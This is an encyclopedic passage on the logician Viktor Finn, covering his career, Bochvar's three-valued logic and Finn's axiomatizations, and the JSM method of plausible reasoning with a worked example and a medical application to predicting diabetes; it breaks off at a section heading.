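# Viktor K. Finn, logician and founder of the JSM method: career, logic and views on artificial intelligence

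## Education, posts, teaching and collaborators

Viktor Konstantinovich Finn (born 15 July 1933) is a Soviet and Russian logician and the founder of the JSM method, a computer procedure named after the initials of the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. The method generates hypotheses about what causes a property from examples that have it and examples that lack it, then uses those hypotheses to predict whether new cases will have the property.

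Finn's work depends on the differences between four kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true, as in a mathematical proof. Induction infers a general statement or a cause from particular cases. For example, a chemist who finds one molecular fragment in every toxic compound in a sample, and in none of the harmless ones, may infer that the fragment causes the toxicity. Analogy extends what is true of one case to a similar one, so the chemist expects a new compound with the same fragment to be toxic too. Abduction goes from facts to a hypothesis that would explain them. In the JSM method, this means accepting hypotheses because they explain the initial examples. Induction, analogy and abduction are forms of plausible reasoning, in which the conclusion can be false even if the premises are true.

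The JSM method combines induction, analogy and abduction in one procedure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Centre for Cognitive Programs and Technologies*, a page from the Russian State University for the Humanities (RSUH) in Moscow, traces the method's induction to Mill and its abduction to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In *Усилители умственных способностей человека* ("Amplifiers of Human Mental Abilities"), a magazine interview with Andrei Morozov (Морозов, 2021), Finn explained why he looked beyond deduction. People who make decisions or do research, he said, not only prove things but also put forward hypotheses, draw analogies and look for explanations.

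### VINITI and the standing of Soviet logic

Math-Net.Ru's *Finn Viktor Konstantinovich*, an entry in a Russian database of mathematicians, links Finn to four Moscow institutions: the Lebedev Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Equipment, which built many of the first Soviet computers; VINITI, the All-Union (later All-Russian) Institute for Scientific and Technical Information; RSUH; and the Federal Research Center "Computer Science and Control" of the Russian Academy of Sciences, which the Academy formed in 2015 by merging older institutes. The entry doesn't date these affiliations, so the chronology of Finn's career has to come mostly from his publications and from RSUH's account of its own teaching.

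VINITI opened in 1952 as the Institute for Scientific Information of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Its staff collected scientific and technical publications from around the world and passed their contents on to Soviet researchers, chiefly through *Referativny Zhurnal* ("Abstract Journal"), a periodical of short article summaries. Alexander Mikhailov, an aircraft engineer who became an information scientist, directed the institute from October 1956 until his death in February 1988.

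An institute of this kind needs logicians as well as translators and subject specialists, because its summaries are useful only if readers can find them. A machine can find a summary only if someone has first defined a language for recording what each document is about, a second language for stating requests, and rules for deciding when a document answers a request. Defining these raises questions about form, meaning and inference. The questions become harder if the system must store the facts in the articles as well as their subjects, and harder still if it must draw conclusions from those facts. Finn later used the term "intelligent system" for a computer system that reasons over a base of facts and knowledge, and an information institute would have been a natural place to want one.

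Politics also helped to bring logic and computing together. In *Russian Logics and the Culture of Impossible*, Tatarchenko, Yermakova and de Mol (2021) follow the career of the Moscow logician Vladimir Uspensky, who was three years older than Finn. When Uspensky trained at Moscow State University in the early 1950s, mathematical logic had so little institutional standing that he wrote his dissertation under the chair in the history of mathematics. The chair had very few students, and Uspensky mostly taught basic mathematics to the rest of the university. In 1954 the *Short Philosophical Dictionary*, an official reference work, condemned cybernetics, the general study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a pseudoscience.

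The line reversed within a year. In 1955, when Finn turned 22, the Soviet Union announced the existence of its computers, and several publications defended cybernetics and counted mathematical logic among its tools. Uspensky and the linguist V. V. Ivanov founded a seminar on mathematical linguistics in 1956, and at a national mathematics conference that summer the organisers put programming in the section for mathematical logic. Tatarchenko and colleagues write about Uspensky's circle, so their account is only context for Finn, but it explains why a logician of his age could expect to find work in institutes devoted to computers and information.

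### Degrees and honours

The Soviet Union had two research degrees, and Russia has kept both. Translating both as "doctorate" obscures the difference between them. The lower is the candidate of sciences. According to HSE, a Moscow university, it is at level 8, "doctoral or equivalent", in the international classification of education, together with the PhD, and its holders can rise to associate professor. The higher, the doctor of sciences, requires another dissertation, usually after years of independent research. Uspensky, for instance, defended his candidate dissertation in 1954 and his doctoral one in 1963.

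Each degree is awarded in a named branch of science, which can indicate the field a logician's work belongs to. The historian of logic Valentin Bazhanov became a doctor of philosophical sciences in 1988, according to AIPS's *Valentin Bazhanov*. Finn's degree is in technical sciences. Math-Net.Ru's *Finn, Viktor Konstantinovich* dates it to 1990, the year he turned 57, and gives the speciality as the theoretical foundations of informatics, the usual Russian term for computer science and the theory of information processing.

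Some researchers found it hard to bring work in computing and logic together. Tatarchenko and colleagues describe the case of Andrei Ershov, one of the first professionally trained Soviet programmers. In 1958 he had a dissertation ready, with a title that presented programming as a branch of the theory of algorithms, but he defended it only in 1962. Documents from the period indicate that the prominent logician Andrei Markov avoided serving on the committee, where his presence would have lent the work authority. By 1990, however, theoretical informatics was a recognised speciality with its own code number.

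"Plausible inferences and plausible reasoning" (1988), which Finn published before his doctorate, runs to 82 pages and appeared in *Itogi Nauki i Tekhniki*, VINITI's series of long surveys. In 1991, after the doctorate, he published a six-page note on the logical construction of the JSM method in the *Doklady*, the Academy of Sciences' journal for short announcements of new results. Both soon appeared in English translation.

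Finn also holds the title of professor, which in Russia is separate from the doctoral degree. When Morozov interviewed him in early 2021, the magazine introduced him as an Honoured Scientist of the Russian Federation, an honorary title the state awards for achievement in research.

### Teaching at RSUH

According to RSUH, it began teaching artificial intelligence in 1992, within structural and applied linguistics, and created a separate Department of Intelligent Systems in the Humanities in 2000. Finn headed the department in early 2021, at age 87.

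Teaching artificial intelligence within a linguistics programme had precedents in Moscow. Structural linguistics treats a language as a system of formal relations between its elements, and its applications include machine translation and document retrieval, which both require logic. The seminar that Uspensky and Ivanov founded in 1956 met in a department of philology, and Uspensky later taught mathematics to students of literature. RSUH, a university for the humanities, similarly taught future linguists to program and to reason formally.

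The department runs a bachelor's and a master's programme. RSUH's *Software and cognitive support of intellectual robots and programming of intellectual systems* describes the master's curriculum. Students receive more linguistic training than most programmers, to prepare them for work on text analysis, machine translation and information retrieval. They also study mathematical logic, probability, statistics, discrete mathematics, several programming languages, data mining and machine learning. Some take part in the robotics research that the department's Center of Intellectual Robotics conducts with the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics.

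Finn's clearest contribution to the curriculum is the course "JSM method for automated support of research", one of nine that RSUH names among the programme's most important. RSUH says that this course and another, on designing ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a field and the relations between them), are based on the research of the professors who teach them. A course on the logic of intelligent systems is also close to Finn's interests. One of the two tracks for master's study, the theoretical foundations of informatics, has the same name and code, 05.13.17, as the speciality of his 1990 doctorate.

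The department also teaches approaches other than Finn's. The same list of nine includes statistical methods of machine learning and soft computing, a family of techniques for handling imprecise information. Graduates have gone to work at the search company Yandex, the language-software company ABBYY, the Russian branch of Samsung and several banks, as well as at the Institute of Sociology, the Computer Science and Control centre and RSUH. These details come from the university's prospectus, which is meant to promote the programme and includes no figures on how many graduates took each kind of job.

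RSUH lists the department's partners as the Moscow University of the Ministry of Internal Affairs, the Institute of Sociology, the Moscow Clinical Scientific and Practical Center and the Computer Science and Control centre. These partners suggest where the department's members have tried to apply the JSM method. The first three correspond closely to fields in which the university reports having JSM systems: criminalistics, sociology and medical diagnostics.

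RSUH also has a Centre for Cognitive Programs and Technologies, on whose board Finn has served. The centre describes the JSM method as a joint creation of the university and VINITI. This may overstate the university's share, because the method existed before RSUH began teaching AI. Finn and two co-authors published their note on its logical construction in 1991, a year before the teaching started, and his long survey of plausible reasoning had appeared in a VINITI series three years before the note. RSUH could add students, partners in other disciplines and new subjects on which to try the method.

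### Collaborators

Math-Net.Ru lists twelve articles by Finn from 1988 to 2022, six of which he wrote with others. The database covers only some journals, so the count greatly understates his output, but the proportion fairly reflects that much of his work was collective. His co-authors were roughly of two kinds, those who worked on the logic and those who helped take it into other fields.

The logician O. M. Anshakov's collaboration with Finn is among the longest on record. Philosophie.ch's *Victor K. Finn* lists a 1982 paper, "Many-Valued Logics as Fragments of Formalized Semantics", which the two wrote with R. Sh. Grigolia and M. I. Zabezhailo for a volume on intensional logic published in Helsinki. The paper contributed to the theory of many-valued logics, which have more truth values than true and false. Finn had also worked on such logics with Dmitrii Bochvar, an older Soviet logician.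 The 1982 paper preceded those in which Finn and his co-authors set out the formal construction of the JSM method. These included a 1991 *Doklady* note on how to build the method as a logical system, which Finn wrote with Anshakov and D. P. Skvortsov.

Maria Mikheyenkova worked with Finn on sociology. Their 2010 article dealt with how to recognise rationality in systems of agents, and in 2011 they published "Plausible Reasoning for the Problems of Cognitive Sociology" in the journal *Logic and Logical Philosophy*. Cognitive sociology, as RSUH uses the phrase, applies formal data analysis to the qualitative material that sociologists collect, such as people's stated opinions and their reasons for them. Sociologists had usually interpreted such material by hand, and Finn and Mikheyenkova aimed to make the reasoning from it explicit enough for a computer to carry out.

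In 2008 Yu. M. Arskii, a director of VINITI, and Finn published a 34-page article whose Russian title means "Principles of constructing intelligent systems". Their collaboration is a sign that the institute's leadership took an interest in Finn's programme when he was already closely involved with RSUH.

O. P. Shesternikova has been Finn's main collaborator in medicine. In 2015 she published a paper, as first author with Finn and three others, on a system for predicting whether patients with chronic pancreatitis (lasting inflammation of the pancreas) will develop diabetes. The following year she and Finn published a new variant of the generalized JSM method, so she has also helped develop the method itself. They returned to medicine in 2022 with a paper, written with K. A. Lesko and L. V. Vinokurova, on predicting when computed tomography is worth using.

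Finn continued to write on his own during these years. His most cited article on Math-Net.Ru, with 27 citations there, is the first part of a 2010 study of Mill's inductive methods in AI systems. His 472-page book *Intellect, Information Society, Humanitarian Knowledge and Education* came out in 2021, and V. B. Tarasov of the Bauman Moscow State Technical University published a seventeen-page review of it in *Philosophy of artificial intelligence, system of cognitive sciences, computer-based support* (Tarasov, 2021). The tomography paper with Shesternikova followed in the year Finn turned 89, and its English translation appeared in 2023.

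## Many-valued logic and the paradoxes

Finn was publishing on many-valued logic by 1971, about a decade before the earliest papers on the JSM method that he and his colleagues later cited. Classical logic assumes that every sentence is either true or false and never both, a principle called bivalence. A many-valued logic allows further truth values, with tables that show how the value of a compound sentence depends on the values of its parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz published the first explicit system in 1920, with a third value for what is merely possible. Finn started from a different third value, "meaningless", which Dmitri Bochvar introduced in 1938 to deal with paradoxes.

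### A sentence equivalent to its own negation

The best-known paradox of this kind is the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is false." If it is true, then it is false, because it describes itself as false. If it is false, then that description is correct, so it is true.

Bochvar concentrated on a version that Bertrand Russell had found inside mathematical logic. Some properties apply to themselves, such as the property of being abstract, which is itself abstract, but others do not, such as the property of being a horse, which is not a horse. Let P be the sentence "The property of not applying to itself applies to itself." If P is true, the property applies to itself, so by definition it does not, and P is false. If P is false, the property does not apply to itself, so by definition it does, and P is true. P is therefore equivalent to not-P.

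Russell avoided the paradoxes with the theory of types, which sorts objects and properties into levels and excludes any formula in which a property applies to itself. Bochvar kept such formulas in the language and set out to prove, within a formal system, that the paradoxical ones are meaningless.

### Bochvar's truth tables

The 1938 paper and its 1943 sequel appear in English in Bochvar's *Two Papers on Partial Predicate Calculus* (1972). The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project published the translation partly because computer programs do not always return a result, so a theory of computation needs a logic that handles undefined cases.

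Bochvar began with a difference between "not-A" and "A is false". When A is true or false, the two agree. But suppose A is meaningless, for example "Seven is married". Then "not-A" is meaningless too, Bochvar argued, whereas "A is false" is meaningful and simply wrong, because A is not false. He called forms like "not-A" internal and forms like "A is false" external. With T for true, F for false and M for meaningless, his tables for a single sentence are:

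| A | not-A (internal) | A is true (external) | A is false (external) | A is meaningless (external) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | T | F | F |
| F | T | F | T | F |
| M | M | F | F | T |

The column "A is true" gives the external assertion operator, which turns every sentence, even a meaningless one, into a sentence that is true or false. For two sentences the tables are:

| A | B | A and B (internal) | A or B (internal) | If A then B (internal) | A is true and B is true (external) |
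|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | T | F | F |
| F | T | F | T | T | F |
| F | F | F | F | T | F |
| T | M | M | M | M | F |
| F | M | M | M | M | F |
| M | T | M | M | M | F |
| M | F | M | M | M | F |
| M | M | M | M | M | F |

In Bochvar's internal tables, one meaningless part makes the whole sentence meaningless. Logicians now call such a value infectious. The American logician Stephen Kleene found the same tables independently. In his better-known "strong" tables, a conjunction with one false part is false, whatever the other part is, so "Two is odd and seven is married" is false there but meaningless in Bochvar's internal tables.

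Because M is infectious, any formula built only from internal connectives takes the value M when its letters do. No such formula is true in every case, not even "A or not-A", so every theorem of Bochvar's logic contains at least one external connective. Karpenko and Tomova (2016), in *Трехзначная логика Бочвара и литеральные паралогики* ("Bochvar's Three-Valued Logic and Literal Paralogics"), describe the logic as having two levels. The internal formulas form the language under study, and the external formulas, whose logic is classical, serve as a metalanguage for proving things about it.

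### P and not-P in two values and in three

An equivalence is true when both sides have the same value. With two values, "P is equivalent to not-P" is false in every row:

| P | not-P | P ≡ not-P |
|---|---|---|
| T | F | F |
| F | T | F |

A classical system that proves this equivalence has proved a contradiction, and from a contradiction it can prove anything. With three values there is one more row. The sign ≡ now stands for an external equivalence, which is true when both sides have the same value and false otherwise:

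| P | not-P | P ≡ not-P | P is meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | F | F |
| F | T | F | F |
| M | M | T | T |

The last two columns agree in every row, so Bochvar's logic has the law that P is equivalent to its own negation exactly when P is meaningless. Deriving "P ≡ not-P" in this system therefore shows that P is meaningless and does not lead to a contradiction.

Bochvar then checked that the derivation of Russell's paradox follows this course. In classical logic it can start from the law "A if and only if A". The internal version of that law does not always hold in Bochvar's system, because it takes the value M when A does, but the external version "A ≡ A" always holds. Substituting "the property φ applies to itself" for A, and taking φ to be the property of not applying to itself, gives P ≡ not-P, where P is the statement that this property applies to itself. So P is meaningless,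 and "P is true" and "P is false" are both false.

Bochvar also treated a paradox that he credited to the mathematician Hermann Weyl. A word is heterological if it lacks the property it names, as "long" does because it is not a long word. The paradox arises when we ask whether "heterological" is itself heterological. Bochvar pointed out that it depends on an assumption from outside logic, that the word names only this property. After adding this assumption as an axiom, he could prove that the paradoxical sentence is meaningless too.

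### Whether the paradoxes return

The external operators make this solution possible, but they also put it at risk. Let Q be the sentence "Q is not true." If Q is true, then "Q is not true" is false. If Q is false or meaningless, then it is not true, so "Q is not true" is true. Since Q is that very sentence, none of the three values fits it, including "meaningless."

Alonzo Church made an objection of this sort when he reviewed the 1938 paper in 1939. He replaced the internal negation in Russell's paradox with another negation and concluded that Bochvar's system was inconsistent. He withdrew the charge in 1940 because he had missed a restriction. Only properties built from internal connectives count as objects to which other properties can apply. A property defined with "is not true" is not among them, so Church's derivation fails. He now found Bochvar's alternative to the theory of types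 interesting, but questioned whether the system was strong enough for the theory of finite numbers or for mathematical analysis, which Bochvar had not discussed.

Bochvar also had not proved in 1938 that the system was consistent. He reported only that his attempts to derive a contradiction had failed. In 1943 he proved consistency for the part of the system without the quantifiers "all" and "some", and outlined a proof by infinitary methods for the whole system.

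A consistency proof leaves the original problem partly open, because the restriction keeps sentences like Q out of the formal system but does not address Q in English. Bonzio and Pra Baldi (2023), in *On the structure of Bochvar algebras*, conclude that Bochvar failed to get rid of the paradoxes, since they resurface. Bonzio, Paoli and Pra Baldi (2024), in *Bochvar algebras*, call the merits of his solution "highly debatable". Both papers still build on his logic, and on Finn's work on it, for other reasons.

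### Finn's axioms

Bochvar had defined his propositional logic by truth tables, accepting every formula that the tables make true in all cases. In 1971, at a congress on logic and the philosophy of science in Bucharest, Finn presented a two-page abstract on the logic's functional properties and axiomatization. Karpenko and Tomova credit him with the first axiomatization.

To axiomatize a logic, one picks a short list of formulas as axioms and a few rules for deriving others from them, so that formulas can be proved instead of checked in a table. The axioms are complete, in the sense relevant here, if every formula that is true in all cases has a proof, and sound if only such formulas do. If both hold, the axioms and the tables define the same logic. A formula with three letters can always be checked in a table of 27 rows, but the axioms show which principles the logic rests on, and the technique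 extends to logics whose tables nobody could write out. A completeness theorem has no bearing on whether "meaningless" is the right verdict on the Liar.

Finn's version has 23 axioms and two sorts of letters, one for sentences that can take any of the three values and one for sentences that can only be true or false. The substitution rule allows only external formulas to replace letters of the second sort. Besides the internal "not", "and" and "or", he used an external implication, A → B, which means "if A is true, then B is true". He did not need a separate assertion operator, because "A is true" can be written as (A → A) → A. Since A → A is always true, the whole formula is true exactly when A is.

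Some familiar laws fail in this system, including contraposition, which infers not-B → not-A from A → B. If A is meaningless and B is false, then A → B is true, because A is not true. But not-B is true and not-A is meaningless, so not-B → not-A is false.

The functional properties of a logic concern which connectives can be defined from which others. Three truth values allow 27 one-place connectives and 19,683 two-place ones, and Bochvar's logic can express only some of them. In 1973 Finn published a finite test for whether a given set of connectives suffices to define all of Bochvar's. Exactly 11 maximal classes of connectives fall short, and a set suffices if and only if it is not contained in any of them. His work on normal forms, standard shapes into which one can rewrite any formula, implies that Bochvar's logic cannot define Łukasiewicz's implication. Łukasiewicz's logic can define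 every connective of Bochvar's, so Bochvar's logic is strictly less expressive. The paper with the normal forms, "An axiomatization of some three-valued logics and their algebras", also introduced the three-element Bochvar algebra, which treats the truth values as objects to calculate with.

### From three values to any finite number

In their 1972 paper "On many-valued logics admitting formalization of the analysis of antinomies", Bochvar and Finn extended Bochvar's connectives from three values to any finite number. An antinomy is a paradox that yields a contradiction. Finn and Grigolia later supplied the algebras and axioms for these logics in *Bochvar's Algebras and Corresponding Propositional Calculi* (1980).

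The n values are evenly spaced numbers from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The negation of x is 1 − x, and disjunction follows the formula

x or y = min( max(x, y), max(x, 1 − x), max(y, 1 − y) ).

Suppose there are five values, with x = 1 and y = ¼. In many other logics, the disjunction would take the larger value, 1. Here the third term is ¾, so the disjunction has the value ¾, which is closer to ½ because y is less definite than x. In general, a compound's value is never further from ½ than that of its least definite part. With three values, this becomes Bochvar's rule that one meaningless part makes the whole meaningless.

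There are also n external operators, J₀ to Jₙ₋₁. The value of Jᵢ(x) is 1 if x has the value i/(n − 1) and 0 otherwise. With three values, J₂, J₁ and J₀ are Bochvar's operators "is true", "is meaningless" and "is false".

Finn and Grigolia define the algebras by 19 axioms. The last is a conditional: if x and y give the same result under every J operator, then x = y. This makes the class of algebras a quasi-variety. Finn and Grigolia state that it is not a variety, which means that no set of equations alone could define it. They also state a representation theorem, by which every such algebra is a combination of algebras with at most n elements. The matching logical calculus has 29 axiom schemes and one rule, modus ponens, which lets one infer B from A and "if A then B". By their completeness theorem, which covers every finite n above 2, a formula is provable if and only if it always takes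 the value 1.

The 1980 text is an abstract of a longer paper and omits the proofs. Bonzio and Pra Baldi also note that Finn and Grigolia proved only weak completeness for the three-valued logic. Their theorem guarantees that one can derive every formula that is always true, but not that one can derive from given premises every conclusion that follows from them. Later researchers closed this gap.

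### Bochvar algebras today

Today, it is mostly algebraic logicians who use these results. Bonzio and Pra Baldi cut the 19 axioms for the three-valued algebras to 13. They also showed how each Bochvar algebra is built from Boolean algebras, the algebras of classical logic, by a construction named after the Polish mathematician Jerzy Płonka. In the smallest interesting case, one component contains true and false and the other contains only "meaningless". Any operation on elements from both components gives "meaningless", which is how infection appears in the algebra.

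Bonzio, Paoli and Pra Baldi went further and proved that a Bochvar algebra can be rebuilt from a single Boolean algebra and a suitable selection of its elements. They credit Finn and Grigolia with introducing Bochvar algebras, but note that the two did not use the standard tools of abstract algebraic logic. They think Bochvar's logic is more promising for fatal errors in computing, where one failed step can crash a whole program, and for the study of what a sentence is about. Bonzio and Pra Baldi similarly suggest possible future uses in debugging and artificial intelligence.

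In the most recent extension, *Modal weak Kleene logics* (2026), Bonzio, Vergottini and Zamperlin add necessity, using Finn and Grigolia's axioms as the base of a logic of possible worlds. "Necessarily A" is meaningless in a world only if A is meaningless in that world. If A is meaningful in one world but meaningless in some world accessible from it, "necessarily A" is false in the first world. Meaninglessness therefore does not spread from one world to another. For external formulas, the system coincides with K, the minimal standard logic of necessity.

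### From paradoxes to plausible reasoning

During the 1980s Finn applied many-valued logic to reasoning from examples, which needs extra values to record the status of a hypothesis given the evidence so far. In Bochvar's logic, by contrast, the third value marks a defect in a sentence. External operators suit Finn's purpose too, because they separate a hypothesis from a statement about its status, and one can reason about the status with classical logic.

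Anshakov and Rychkov (1985), in *On the axiomatization of finite-valued logical calculi*, gave a general method for constructing complete calculi for finite-valued logics. This was not enough for the JSM method, because its truth values also record the number of inference steps behind a hypothesis, which has no upper limit. Anshakov, Finn and Skvortsov (1989) dealt with logics of this kind in *On axiomatization of many-valued logics associated with formalization of plausible reasonings*. According to a summary on the MaRDI portal, a mathematical database, these logics have infinitely many truth values but only finitely many types of value, and are meant to formalize reasoning such as Mill's inductive methods.

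The logics also have an unusual kind of quantifier, which ranges over finite sequences of any length. Such a quantifier could help express Mill's methods, because an ordinary formula mentions a fixed number of objects, and a researcher looking for what several cases have in common does not know in advance how many cases there will be.

Anshakov and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for such a logic to have an axiomatization, that is, a consistent system of axioms and rules in which every formula valid under the logic's semantic definition has a proof. Axioms are useful here because a logic with infinitely many values has no finite truth table. The theorem does not make the hypotheses more certain, since their truth still depends on the examples and on the rules that lead from examples to causes.

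## How the JSM method generates and tests hypotheses

Finn set out to formalize the inductive methods in Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843), which are rules for finding causes by comparing cases. In the method of agreement, a researcher collects cases in which a phenomenon occurs and looks for what they have in common. If the cases share only one circumstance, Mill concluded, it is the cause or the effect of the phenomenon. For example, if ten guests fall ill after a dinner and the fish is the only dish that all ten ate, a researcher using this method would conclude that the fish made them ill.

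In the method of difference, the researcher compares a case in which the phenomenon occurs with one in which it does not, where the only difference in circumstances is one present only in the first case. That circumstance is the effect, the cause or an indispensable part of the cause of the phenomenon. Two guests would make such a pair if they ate the same meal, except that only one had the fish, and only that guest fell ill. Real cases seldom match this closely, so Mill also described a joint method, which compares a group of cases with the phenomenon to a group without it.

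In the late 1970s, Finn proposed a procedure for making such comparisons by computer. Kwuida and Ignatov (2021), in *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, describe it as an attempt to state induction in purely deductive form. Once a researcher has chosen the examples and rules, calculation determines which hypotheses follow from them.

After the 1988 survey and the 1991 note, two Russian collections of work on the method appeared in 2009. Anshakov edited the one on the method's logical and epistemological foundations, and Finn edited the one on hypothesis generation in intelligent systems. In 2010, besides his two-part study of Mill's methods, Finn published a shorter article on how to tell which hypotheses are stable enough to count as regularities.

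### Three steps and four truth values

The procedure starts from a fact base, a collection of objects, each with a set of attributes. If the objects are patients, the attributes might be symptoms and test results. The researcher knows that some objects have the property under study (the positive examples) and that others lack it (the negative examples). The rest are undecided.

The method begins with induction. A program compares the positive examples and treats each set of attributes shared by two or more of them as a candidate cause of the property. Many versions add a ban on counterexamples, which rejects a candidate if any negative example has all of its attributes. The program compares the negative examples in the same way to find causes of the property's absence.

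In the next step, called analogy, the program applies the surviving hypotheses to the undecided objects. If an object has all the attributes in a positive hypothesis, but does not have all the attributes in any negative one, the program predicts that it has the property.

The abduction step then checks whether the hypotheses explain the initial examples. A positive example has an explanation if it contains at least one positive hypothesis, and a negative example if it contains at least one negative hypothesis. If the hypotheses explain all or nearly all of the examples, the researcher accepts them. Otherwise the fact base needs more examples or better attributes, and the procedure starts again.

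Statements about causes and objects can take four types of truth value: 1 (true), −1 (false), 0 (contradictory) and τ (undetermined). A contradictory statement has evidence on both sides, and an undetermined one does not have enough on either. The value is recorded with the number of inference steps used to reach it, which in the first round is 0 for an observed fact, 1 for a cause and 2 for a prediction.

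### A worked example

Let the positive examples be {a,b,c} and {a,b,d} and the negative examples {c,d,e} and {c,d,f}, where each letter stands for an attribute. A hypothesis needs at least two supporting examples, and the ban on counterexamples applies.

The positive examples share {a,b}. Neither negative example contains a or b, so {a,b} survives as a hypothesis for the property. The negative examples share {c,d}. One positive example has c and the other has d, but neither has both, so {c,d} survives as a hypothesis against the property. The two hypotheses explain all four examples, and the researcher can accept them. Four new cases then give the four possible outcomes:

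| New case | Contains {a,b} | Contains {c,d} | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b,g} | yes | no | has the property (1) |
| {c,d,g} | no | yes | lacks the property (−1) |
| {a,b,c,d} | yes | yes | contradictory (0) |
| {a,c,g} | no | no | undetermined (τ) |

Now suppose a new negative example, {a,b,e}, is added. It contains both a and b, so the hypothesis {a,b} is rejected. The positive examples share nothing else, so no positive hypothesis remains. The case {a,b,g} becomes undetermined, and both positive examples lose their explanation. The abductive check therefore fails, and the researcher has to look for more examples or for an attribute that separates {a,b,e} from the positive cases.

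The new example also produces a second negative hypothesis, {e}, because it shares e with {c,d,e} and no positive example has e. The negative hypotheses now explain all three negative examples. The case {a,b,c,d}, which was contradictory, becomes negative because only {c,d} still applies to it.

Without the ban, {a,b} would have survived, because a single negative example is not enough to support an opposing hypothesis.

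### Hypotheses as formal concepts

The induction step has an equivalent in formal concept analysis, a branch of lattice theory that Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (Ignatov, 2017) defines a formal concept as follows. For a set of objects A, let A′ be the set of attributes that all of them have. For a set of attributes B, let B′ be the set of objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) in which A′ = B and B′ = A, where A is called the extent and B the intent. For example, among an equilateral triangle, a right-angled triangle, a rectangle and a square, the rectangle and the square form the extent of a concept whose intent is "four vertices and a right angle".

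A positive hypothesis is then a non-empty set of attributes H that meets two conditions:

- H is the intent of a formal concept among the positive examples.
- No negative example has every attribute in H.

In the worked example, {a,b} is an intent but {a} is not, because every positive example that has a also has b. So {a,c,g}, which has a without b, remains undetermined. *A Meta-Learning Algorithm for Interrogative Agendas* (Acar, De Domenico and colleagues, 2023) gives a looser definition, which admits any set of attributes that some positive example has and no negative example has. Under that definition, {a} would be a hypothesis and {a,c,g} would count as positive. The stricter definition assumes less about which of the shared attributes is responsible for the effect.

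Under the formal-concept definition, the intent of a single positive example can be a hypothesis if no negative example contains it. A researcher who wants at least two supporting examples has to add that condition.

### Regularities in a growing fact base

A hypothesis that fits the current fact base may fail on a later one, as {a,b} did. *On the definition of empirical regularities by the JSM method* (Finn, 2012), the English version of the shorter 2010 article, defines empirical regularities that a program can find with JSM reasoning and divides them into laws and weaker tendencies. *The Heuristics of Detection of Empirical Regularities by JSM Reasoning* (Finn and Shesternikova, 2018) develops the procedure for finding them. The researcher builds a sequence of fact bases, each containing the one before it, runs the method on each, and records the truth value of every hypothesis at every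 stage.

To count as an empirical law, a hypothesis about a cause must keep the same value, true or false, throughout the sequence. At least one prediction based on it must also keep its value, and the share of examples with an explanation must stay above a chosen threshold. In the worked example, {c,d} passes this test when {a,b,e} is added. It remains a negative hypothesis, {c,d,g} remains a negative prediction, and all the negative examples have explanations at both stages.

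The test is less demanding than it may sound, because each fact base includes the earlier ones and a hypothesis therefore never loses its supporting examples. Under the rule of agreement with the ban, a positive hypothesis can be rejected only if a new negative example contains it, so the severity of the test depends on how many new negative examples are added and how varied they are. Later versions of the method also change the order in which examples are added, but this adds no new evidence.

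### Diabetes in patients with chronic pancreatitis

Chronic pancreatitis can damage the pancreas enough to cause pancreatogenic (type 3c) diabetes. Shesternikova, Pankratova and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligent system for chronic pancreatitis patient's diabetes development prediction*, applied the JSM method to predicting this complication and used a sequence of nested fact bases for the first time. The case histories came from a Moscow gastroenterology institute, and each became a record of nearly 40 fields, including age, alcohol use, operations, hormone levels and genetic mutations.

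Shesternikova (2016), in *On an application of intelligent JSM-system, predicting chronic pancreatitis patients' diabetes development*, describes two experiments. In the first, the negative examples included patients with other kinds of diabetes. In the second, Shesternikova removed these patients as noise. The fact bases grew as follows:

| Stage | First experiment: with / without type 3c diabetes | Second experiment: with / without |
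|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 61 | 21 / 54 |
| 2 | 33 / 90 | 34 / 80 |
| 3 | 38 / 115 | 39 / 99 |

Shesternikova tested 16 strategies, each of which paired one of four rules for positive hypotheses with one of four rules for negative ones. The system made predictions for the same ten patients each time, and Shesternikova then compared them with the actual diagnoses. Four of these strategies used agreement alone and differed only in the ban on counterexamples. With the largest fact base of the first experiment, they gave these results:

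| Ban on counterexamples | Correct | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| For positive and negative hypotheses | 8 | 2 |
| For positive hypotheses only | 5 | 5 |
| For negative hypotheses only | 4 | 6 |
| None | 1 | 9 |

Without the ban, so many hypotheses survived that nine of the ten patients matched conflicting ones. One other strategy also got eight right. It used the ban on both sides and added a version of Mill's method of difference to the positive rule, but the addition did not change the score.

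Eight correct predictions out of ten are weak evidence of accuracy. Six of the ten patients did not have type 3c diabetes, so predicting that nobody had it would have been right six times. A 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Shesternikova also ranked the strategies by their success on these same ten patients, so the best score partly reflects selection.

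Other results were more favourable. Under the best strategies in the first experiment, the share of positive examples with an explanation rose from 85% to 97% as the fact base grew, and the share of negative examples from 79% to 90%. Removing the noise did not change the best score of eight, but two weaker strategies each gained a correct prediction. Two positive hypotheses now qualified as laws under all 16 strategies, where none had before. The comparison is imperfect because the second experiment also had one more positive example at each stage, which removing negative examples does not explain.

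Medical experts rated the hypotheses from 1 (meaningless) to 4 (most convincing). Only one hypothesis in the first experiment received the lowest rating. It linked the absence of diabetes to an illness of five to ten years and mild digestive insufficiency, and it did not appear in the second experiment. Two of the hypotheses with the highest rating also concerned the absence of diabetes, and both included blood sugar of 4.5 to 6.5 millimoles per litre. An expert may find such a hypothesis convincing even though it explains little, because doctors diagnose diabetes by high blood sugar, and a reading in or near the normal range comes close to restating that the disease is absent.

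Shesternikova, Finn and colleagues (2023) studied type 3c diabetes again in *Application of the JSM Method of Automated Research Support to Predict Diabetes*, using a generalized version of the method in which the causal relation has three terms instead of two.

### Computed tomography and birch bark

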